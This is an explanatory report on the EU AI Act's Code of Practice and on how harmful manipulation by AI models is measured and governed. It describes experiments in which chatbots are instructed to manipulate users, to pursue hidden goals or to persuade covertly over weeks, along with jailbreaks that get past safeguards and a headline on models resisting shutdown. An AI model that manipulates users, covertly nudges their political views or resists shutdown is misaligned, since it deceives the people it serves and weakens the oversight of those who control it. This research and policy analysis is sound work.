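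The company applies its criteria to each risk and to the overall systemic risk. Several risks that are each barely acceptable could therefore be unacceptable together, but the chapter gives no method for adding up, for example, a risk of manipulation and a risk of cyberattacks.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. A finding that they are unacceptable can therefore stop work on an unreleased model. The provider also has to act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. It may restrict access, hold back the release, or withdraw a model already on the market, as necessary. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

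Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, blocking some requests or answers, training the model to refuse certain tasks, and giving access to vetted users first. The chatbot company might block requests for hundreds of versions of the same political message. Its safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get around them. How the company releases the model also matters, because a filter on its own servers won't stop someone who downloads the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and runs the model elsewhere.

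### Forecasting the next tier

In its Framework, the company must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on forecasts made with other providers. The second draft required more, including estimates for every tier not yet reached and intermediate signs that a model was getting close.

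These forecasts are useful because the Framework must also describe, in general terms, the safeguards each tier would require. If the chatbot company expects third-tier persuasion within nine months, it should already know which safeguards it would need, and the AI Office can ask whether they will be ready. However, nobody can forecast capabilities very reliably, and signatories accept the duty on the understanding that their statements about future developments may change. CADE reported that signatories discussed forecasting at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where they and the AI Office consider how to apply the Code.

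### Models similar to one already assessed

A provider can skip some of the work on a new version of a model, such as a smaller, cheaper or slightly altered one, if that version is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model can serve as a reference if it went through a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report, or if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In both cases, the provider must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

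The provider then compares the two models separately for each risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on quick, relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

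A model that passes does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it passes for every risk, the provider also does not have to update its report every six months. The provider must still identify the model's risks and run the benchmarks, because otherwise it could not show that the two models are similar.

This exemption makes sense for a compressed copy of an assessed chatbot, but much less sense if the company added a memory of each user's past conversations. The model could then tailor its arguments to a user's fears and political views, even though its benchmark scores might stay the same. That would be a new scenario for manipulation, so the exemption should not apply to that risk.

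The exemption also has two weaknesses. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. And a version that qualifies as similar could, after completing its own assessment, become the reference for the next version. Several increases in risk, each immaterial on its own, might then add up to a large one. Providers have to allow for uncertainty in these comparisons, but the appendix doesn't require them to compare each new version with the original model. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

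### Monitoring after release

Once a model is on the market, the provider must keep checking whether the model's risks are still acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list eleven kinds of monitoring, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of social media for patterns of misuse. Providers must consider the list, but they don't have to use every method on it. If they offer their own products based on the model, they must also monitor it in those products.

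Monitoring can reveal things that tests before release cannot. The chatbot company might see 5,000 accounts asking for slightly different versions of the same false story, which would suggest a coordinated campaign. It could also find out how often users ask when to vote and get a wrong answer. But it can't follow a message once a user copies it to another platform. It sees even less when people download the model and run it themselves, because it has no record of their conversations.

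The Signatory Taskforce discussed this kind of evidence on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office presented how analysing real-world use could support monitoring and contribute to risk assessments, which it saw as a complement to tests before release. Usage data would be especially valuable for assessing misinformation, because the damage depends heavily on what people ask and how many receive the same false answer. But the data come from private conversations, in which people may reveal their political views or health problems. The Code's list of methods includes "privacy-preserving" logging, which could help a company find broad patterns without staff reading individual chats.

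### Who decides what is acceptable

In every version of the Code, the provider sets the acceptable level of risk. The drafts differed in how far they limited its choice.

The first draft asked providers to sort sources of risk into "tiers of severity", with at least one tier marking a level that would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards. The drafters had not settled on the tiers and asked readers whether a standard was emerging. They also wondered whether "severity" was the right word, since risk also depends on probability. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that each company would also write its own process for deciding whether to proceed, including when to seek outside input, such as from regulators. The final text weakens the provision on outside input, and has the Framework describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision.

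The second draft came closest to setting a common limit. It would have required providers to define an "unacceptable" tier for every risk they identified and, where possible, to base the tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies. Providers would also have had to follow any AI Office guidance on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk", so the AI Office could have set the limit itself.

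A later draft, apparently the third, asked providers to define the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis. The final text requires neither an unacceptable tier nor a common scale. It still requires providers to read the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, but it omits the clause about guidance on the unacceptable level. Two companies with equally persuasive models could therefore define different tiers and make opposite decisions about release while both following the Code.

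Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, objected that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Besides the tiers, companies also decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. She argued that nobody holds companies accountable for these choices or makes them disclose the choices as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

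Signatories have to justify their criteria for accepting risks in the Framework, and explain in the Model Report why the risks are acceptable and how they decided to proceed. They also have to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and give the AI Office evidence of them on request. These duties mostly inform the regulator. The public may see only a summary, and even the AI Office has to compare documents that use different scales. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template Framework based mainly on the Code, with sections on risk acceptance, similar models and timelines to higher tiers. If companies used the same headings, their Frameworks would be easier to compare, but they could still set different limits on acceptable risk.

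Another reply to the objection is that providers can't choose any criteria they like, because they must follow the state of the art. This duty is strongest for methods, since tests, risk models and estimates must all be at least state of the art. Risk tiers and safety margins need only be "appropriate", although the Framework that contains them must be state of the art as a whole. The final text defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond "best practice", which is what providers of these models accept as best.

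The second draft set a more independent standard for tests, under which a method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators available. It also proposed that 80% of the tests behind the highest tier should meet this standard and that half of them should have been reproduced. These targets were dropped along with the other KPIs.

The AI Office receives every signatory's Framework and can object to weak criteria, but before a company's first release under the Code it might have only about a week to do so. The company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and then has five business days to share it. The chapter doesn't require the company to wait for approval.

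Competition could also weaken a company's limits. At the July 2026 meeting, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* described these as covering cases where a provider might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

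The chapter makes no exception for competition, so a provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. A provider can get around this with a marginal-risk clause, which changes what it counts as acceptable. If five companies each release a highly persuasive chatbot because the other four are doing so, each can say that it has added little to the risk of manipulation, even though voters now face all five.

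## How harmful manipulation is measured, and what signatories do about it

A company that sets limits for its models needs a test that shows whether a model has reached them. For harmful manipulation, the test has to show whether people changed their beliefs or did something they would not otherwise have done. Reading the model's output is not enough, because a message can be full of threats and flattery and still convince nobody.

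A persuasion test also needs a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a rent cap at 50 out of 100 on average, and their average rises to 58 after they talk to a chatbot that argues for the cap. Part of the rise may come from thinking about the subject for ten minutes, or from wanting to please the researchers. If a second group talks to a chatbot about gardening and its average support for the cap rises from 50 to 51, the persuasion itself accounts for about seven points. To find out how much its model adds to what a campaign could do without it, a provider also needs a third group that talks to a human campaigner or reads a leaflet.

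The setting should also match the risk scenario. At the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 27 March 2026, the research organisation Transluce proposed sorting manipulation scenarios by how people are exposed. A test designed for one kind of exposure can miss the others. In the invented case of the foreign intelligence service, voters only see posts, so an experiment in which people chat with the model would measure something the service isn't doing.

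### Persuasive conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on chatbots. They involved nearly 77,000 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, moved opinions 11.8 points further than the control condition. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

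The same experiments raise a problem for the AI Act's compute threshold. A tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the first phase. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an older GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training the small model took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, which they place above the threshold. Even so, a company or campaign could build a persuasive chatbot around a model that the Code's safety chapter doesn't cover.

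Personalised targeting, which the Code includes in its definition of harmful manipulation, had less effect than many people feared. Giving models information about a participant's views and background added less than half a point on average.

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots argued for a candidate. The 2,306 participants in the American experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In a commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained after a month. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a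 chatbot that favoured her. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) found this shift roughly four times as large as the effect of political advertisements from 2016 and 2020. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. A provider that tested its model only on obscure policies would therefore overestimate how much the model could shift opinions in a presidential race.

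In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, who are a harder baseline to beat than advertisements because people can argue with them. The researchers matched members of the public with either an AI model or a human persuader and didn't tell them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

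The AI's advantage came mostly from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. This result can guide safeguards as well as tests. A provider could shorten or slow down a chatbot's political answers, though this would probably make the chatbot less useful for people who want a thorough explanation.

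In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Several models are already more persuasive than professionals in text chats of about 15 minutes. That is half of what the invented chatbot company's third tier required. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would keep this advantage over months of daily conversation.

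### Actions and manipulative techniques

The Code's definition covers behaviour as well as beliefs, and a model that is good at changing one may not be good at changing the other. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to talk with a model about a real petition, which they could then sign with their name and email address. Compared with a control group, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used new persuasion strategies.

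The researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes and how many signatures it gathered. Filling the conversation with information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A provider that measured only beliefs could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise sympathisers, or perhaps to discourage them from voting. However, signing a petition takes little effort, so the result may not apply to voting.

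All of these experiments measure persuasion, which can be honest. Google DeepMind's researchers tried to measure manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third read cards with one-sided arguments, as a baseline without AI. Besides changes in belief, the researchers recorded whether people would sign a petition, give up part of a bonus payment or ask to see an adviser.

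In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of replies from the model that was not instructed to manipulate. Both models changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but the more manipulative model had no significant advantage over the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor substitute for an experiment with people, although a high count may be objectionable in itself.

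The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Participants in India often responded differently from those in the UK and the US, which is a reason for providers assessing risks at EU level to test in several member states and languages. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study using a model to produce manipulative content for others to spread, so their method suits the companion app much better than the intelligence service.

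### Persuasion and false claims

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 factual claims the chatbots made, mostly with an AI model whose ratings the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the most persuasive approach, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

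When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. A more likely explanation for the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because one training method made models more accurate without changing how persuasive they were.

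Vargiu and Nai noted that in the election experiments in all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although the models had instructions to stick to facts.

People seem to be bad at noticing when they are told false things. In the experiment with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. A provider would therefore get little warning from user complaints.

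Given these findings, testing for manipulation can also cover some of the misinformation that the Code's mandatory list left out. A provider that runs these tests will have thousands of persuasive conversations on file, and it can check the claims in them with little extra work. The accuracy rate would measure how much false content the model produces when used to persuade, whether or not anyone intended it. It wouldn't show how often the model makes mistakes when a user simply asks for the date of an election.

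### Ordinary use and real campaigns

Almost all of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

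The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the researchers estimated that the hidden method shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and that the open one shifted them by 21.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Participants who did see it changed their views little, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument. The persuasion also harmed the service, since participants rated the chatbot as more biased and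 were less willing to keep using it.

Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the scenario of a companion app that nudges its users towards a candidate, and it makes that scenario look less alarming without ruling it out. The researchers kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. Users may also trust a companion app more than people trust a service they have known for a month. But Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

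*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* offers some evidence about content that people read without talking to a model. In its experiment, AI-written policy messages moved readers' views by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an AI had written the message made no significant difference, even though nearly all of them believed the label. The intelligence service's posts might have a similar effect, but only on people who read them to the end, as participants in a study do.

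Hackenburg and colleagues point to reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Their references include a case study by Convos on an election to the Wisconsin Supreme Court and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. Such reports can establish that an operation used AI, but not that it changed many minds. A covert campaign still has to find people willing to answer a stranger. The same researchers note that audience size usually varies far more than the persuasiveness of a message, so a very persuasive model can still have very little influence.

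A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience for any political claims the chatbot makes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. The episode drew attention because the claims were so out of place. It shows how quickly a fault or a change of instructions can put such claims in front of users, but it isn't evidence that users believed them.

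### From a measured effect to a number of votes

To judge how severe a risk is, a provider has to use experimental results to estimate the effect on a whole population. A simple estimate multiplies the effect on each person by the number of people reached and by the share of the effect that lasts until it matters.

Suppose the companion app has four million adult users in one country, and its operator wants them to vote for a particular candidate. In the starting case, 400,000 users have a real conversation about the election, the conversations raise their support for the candidate by three percentage points, and a third of the effect lasts until election day a month later. The candidate then gains 400,000 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 4,000 votes. The other rows show the result under different assumptions.

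| Case | Effect, in percentage points | People reached | Share persisting | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 400,000 | one third | 4,000 |
| Voters have no firm views | 21 | 400,000 | one third | 28,000 |
| Few users discuss the election | 3 | 20,000 | one third | 200 |
| Every user discusses it | 3 | 4,000,000 | one third | 40,000 |
| The vote is the next day | 3 | 400,000 | all | 12,000 |
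| The vote is many months away | 3 | 400,000 | 14% | 1,680 |
| All assumptions low | 2 | 20,000 | 14% | 56 |
| All assumptions high | 21 | 4,000,000 | all | 840,000 |

The effects, and the shares of them that persist, come from the experiments above. The numbers of people are invented, but the lowest, 0.5% of users, is loosely based on real usage. About 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The share of users who ever raise the subject must be higher, since one person has many conversations.

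The highest estimate is 15,000 times the lowest. The number of people reached contributes most to this range, varying by a factor of 200, compared with about ten for the effect and seven for persistence. The high case is hardly believable, since it would require every user to discuss the election the day before the vote and to have no firm views about it. The table also counts a three-point move on a preference scale as three extra votes per 100 people, but the true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how many people were close to changing their minds.

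Hidden persuasion needs a different calculation because the estimate of one percentage point covers everyone who used the altered chatbot, including those who never saw the argument. If the operator ran the scheme on all four million users until election day, it would gain 40,000 votes, ten times the starting case. But the experiment's margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the result could be anywhere from 64,000 votes lost to 148,000 gained. A provider could honestly describe the same result as negligible per user or as potentially decisive in a close race.

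### How Google and OpenAI treat the risk

Risk tiers based on a model's capabilities deal mainly with the first factor in this calculation. Google DeepMind (2025) set such a threshold in September 2025, when it announced the third version of its safety framework. The new "critical capability level" concerned models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

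That wording rightly requires evidence of a change in what people believe or do, but it doesn't define how large a change is substantial. The company might count the 11.8-point effect from the 2025 experiments as substantial, or disregard it because most of it fades. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro. Their comparison with one-sided cards shows whether the model influences people more than a leaflet would, but not how it compares with a skilled campaigner.

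The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* added lower warning levels for some risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model stays below the critical level, and it can still release a model that reaches that level once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In judging this, Google may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case it expects its own release to add little risk. The AI Office wanted signatories to reserve this marginal-risk reasoning for exceptional circumstances. It could easily apply to manipulation, because models from several companies already persuade people better than professionals do.

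Those models differ in persuasiveness, however. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. Velez and colleagues compared frontier models with real campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), and likewise found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models generally more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI. A company that excused a release by pointing to its competitors' models would need a comparison of this kind to show that the models were similar.

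OpenAI has moved away from testing for persuasion before release. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. An outside AI safety researcher, quoted anonymously in Fortune (2025), thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through the company's terms of service instead. He argued that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

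After signing the Code, OpenAI had to address the risk again. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had strengthened its safety work in line with the EU framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. It defines three tiers for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", the word Google DeepMind (2026) used for its own threshold. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

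Its definition of manipulation also differs slightly from the Code's. It refers to the distortion of "human behavior" and omits beliefs, although its examples include campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The document's general description of severe harm gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples, but a campaign that convinced millions of people of a false story might never produce a death toll or a dollar figure.

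OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". This argument has some merit, because the number of people reached is the most important factor in the calculation above and no laboratory experiment can measure it. A company that monitors its own service can also close the accounts behind a campaign.

Replacing testing with monitoring, though, is hard to reconcile with the Code's rules on evaluation and tiers. The unredacted Framework sent to the AI Office may contain more than the public summary, but the summary alone does not meet the requirement for tiers. The claim that manipulation is too difficult to test in advance has also weakened since 2025. Google's researchers have run such a test with more than 10,000 people, and the UK's AI Security Institute has helped run several more. OpenAI could use the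 same methods to measure how persuasive a model is, and use monitoring to measure how many people it reaches.

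## What providers report, to whom and when

OpenAI's published policy on manipulation is a shortened version of a document it sends to the AI Office. Signatories also send the Office a file on each model and reports on serious incidents, but publish at most summaries of these. They keep further records in case the Office asks for them.

| Document | Main contents | Recipient | Deadline | Redactions allowed |
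|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Proof that the model meets the condition for systemic risk | Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will | None listed |
| Framework | How the company assesses, accepts and reduces risks | AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms it | None |
| Model Report | The assessment of one model and the reasons for releasing it | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Only what national security law requires |
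| Serious-incident report | The harm, the model's part in it and the response | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for the first report | Only what other EU law requires |
| Records | Details of the model, its tests and its safeguards | AI Office, on request | None set | None listed |
| Public summaries | Short versions of the Framework and Model Report | Everyone | None set | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |

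### The notification and the Framework

The notification under Article 52 is usually simple, because a company can cite the amount of computation it used or plans to use. The start of the two-week period is less clear. A company plans a large training run long before the run ends, so it could argue about when it "became known" that the model would cross the threshold.

Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories were to estimate a model's training computation before training began and notify the AI Office if the estimate was over the threshold. The second draft, published by the European Commission, gave them two weeks to notify and exempted models they had strong reason to believe they would never put on the EU market. The final version of the chapter has no Measure on this notification, so providers have only the Act's wording to follow.

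The notification date still matters under the Code because the company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. To confirm it, the company must get the approvals that its own rules require. A company that notifies the Commission early therefore has to write down its limits before it has test results that might tempt it to change them.

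The Framework has to set out the criteria for accepting risks, the tiers and the forecasts, as well as who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risks and how the company will update the document. The company must review the Framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it. The company checks whether its procedures are good enough for its current models and those it expects to have over the next year. It also checks whether it followed the procedures, and records every lapse and the reason for it.

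The second draft would have required signatories to send the AI Office their assessment of whether the Framework was adequate. The final text requires them to send only the Framework and its updates. If a company promised in its Framework to test every model for manipulation and then skipped a test, it would have to record the lapse, but the rules on the Framework don't require it to send that record to the AI Office unless asked.

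### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report applies the Framework to one model. It first describes how the company built the model, what the model can do, and how people use it or are likely to. The company must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse to discuss and its system prompt. The system prompt is the instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins, which users normally don't see. The AI Office could therefore learn from the report if a company had instructed its chatbot to favour one side in a political dispute.

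The central part of a provider's report is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The Code's first draft mentioned cost-benefit analyses as a possible justification for releasing a model, and the second encouraged companies to consider the benefits of release. The final text mentions neither. A company can still describe how useful its model is, but it has to show that the risks themselves are acceptable.

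The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is useful because it commits the company in advance to what would change its conclusion. For example, a company might write that its conclusion assumes users cannot make the model remember earlier conversations. If it later added this feature, it would find it hard to argue that nothing important had changed.

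The Code of Practice requires the company to provide as evidence all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to describe the tasks, the scoring and the work done to bring out the model's full abilities. Where people have done the same task, the company compares the model's score with theirs. The company also includes a few sample inputs and outputs and any available reports by outside evaluators.

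For each systemic risk, the company must compare the risk the model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses at its full abilities. A propagandist who gets around the safeguards has something close to the model at its full abilities, so a large gap between the two risks means that safety depends heavily on the safeguards working. The second draft had a KPI for this comparison, with a target of 100% of identified risks. The final text drops the KPI, but little was lost because it requires the comparison outright.

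Finally, the company outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and reports anything that changes the risks more widely, such as a new training method that makes models much more capable. Small and medium-sized companies may go into less detail.

### When the AI Office gets the report

The first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office each report before the decision it concerned, including the decision to release a model, and to send the same report they used internally. The second draft dropped both requirements. Providers worried that sending a report in advance might imply they needed approval, so the drafters made it due at release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. Respondents also warned that legal departments might start vetting research on systemic risks if internal reports had to go to the regulator. This worry is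 reasonable, but without the requirement it is harder to know whether the AI Office sees the arguments that persuaded a company's managers.

The first draft required a report for every model with systemic risk that a signatory developed, but the later texts require one only for models that it places on the market. A company that uses a model only internally therefore doesn't have to report on it separately, although the plans described in another model's report may give the AI Office some idea of what is coming.

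The final text also allows a company to send the full report up to 15 business days after release, if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report with its justification and any wider changes in the risks. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, so the public could be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office receives most of the evidence for the company's argument.

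After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days after the update is confirmed. Companies must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, for example because the model has not changed.

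If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update to its report, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before the change reaches users. This could matter for cases like Grok's unprompted political claims. A signatory planning to change its chatbot's instructions would have to assess the change first if it materially altered the model's tendencies. But an unauthorised or accidental change would reach users before anyone had assessed it.

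### A sample report on manipulation

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example calls its new model Calder. The figures and events below are invented, but the deadlines come from the Act and the Code.

In its report, the company uses the two scenarios for harmful manipulation from that example, the foreign agency's mass-produced posts and the companion app.

To study persuasion in conversation, the company recruited 6,000 adults in Germany, Poland and Spain. Some discussed a policy for 15 minutes with a version of Calder without safeguards, some with the release version, and some with professional campaigners. A control group talked to Calder about gardening. Relative to the control group, the version without safeguards moved opinions by 9 points on a 100-point scale, the release version by 5 and the campaigners by 7.

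In its Framework, the company had defined the third tier, which it considers unacceptable, as starting 5 points above professional campaigners. Tiers depend on what a model can do, so the company uses the result without safeguards, which is 2 points above the campaigners. It keeps a safety margin of 2 points, so it would treat a lead of 3 points or more as too high. Allowing for the experiment's margin of error, Calder's lead is between 1.2 and 2.8 points, so it narrowly passes.

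For the posts, testers asked each version for 500 messages meant to keep one party's supporters from voting. The version without safeguards wrote all of them, and the release version wrote 70. With the release version, an agency would need about seven times as many attempts to get the same number of posts, which would slow it down and make it easier to detect. The company rates the probability of a successful campaign as "likely" without safeguards and "unlikely" with them. It rates the severity as "high" in both cases because a successful campaign would do as much damage either way.

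The company concludes that the risk is acceptable because Calder is below the third tier by more than the safety margin and because the release version refuses most requests for such posts. It states that this conclusion would no longer hold in any of these cases:

- A new test puts Calder's lead over professional campaigners at 3 points or more.
- Calder gains a memory of earlier conversations.
- A campaign gets past the safeguards for more than a week.

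An official could check the arithmetic but would still have to ask why the third tier starts at 5 points rather than 3. The evidence on the companion app is also weak because each conversation in the experiment lasted only 15 minutes.

The report must also describe how the company looked for other systemic risks. Suppose Calder gave wrong answers to 31 of 1,000 questions about voting procedures, and the company decided that false content was not a systemic risk because older models make more such mistakes. The AI Office might learn very little about this decision, because the Code expressly requires a justification only for the risks that the company did identify.

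| Date | Event | Applicable deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company approves a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations | |
| 22 January | It notifies the Commission | 25 January, two weeks after the decision |
| 17 February | It confirms its Framework | 19 February, four weeks after the notification |
| 24 February | It gives the AI Office the Framework | 24 February, five business days after confirmation |
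| 12 April to 14 May | The company and outside evaluators test Calder | |
| 1 June | Calder goes on the market, and the AI Office gets the Model Report | 1 June, or 22 June with an interim report |
| 4 October | The company discovers a campaign that has got past the safeguards for ten days | |
| 22 October | It confirms an updated Model Report after a new assessment | "A reasonable amount of time" |
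| 29 October | It gives the AI Office the update | 29 October, five business days after confirmation |

In this timeline, the AI Office has the Framework more than three months before release, which gives it time to object to the tiers. It learns about the campaign much later. If the posts were about an election on 17 October, the update would arrive 12 days after the vote. The company would have to report the campaign sooner only if it counted as a serious incident.

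### Reports on serious incidents

The final Code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The examples in the table are invented.

| Harm | First report due within | How false content could lead to it |
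|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A forged order persuades staff to shut down a power plant in a way that wrecks it |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | A fake message from a manager persuades an employee to hand over passwords |
| Death | 10 days | Someone dies after replacing their medicine with an invented cure |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | A false rumour starts a riot in which people burn down a hostel |

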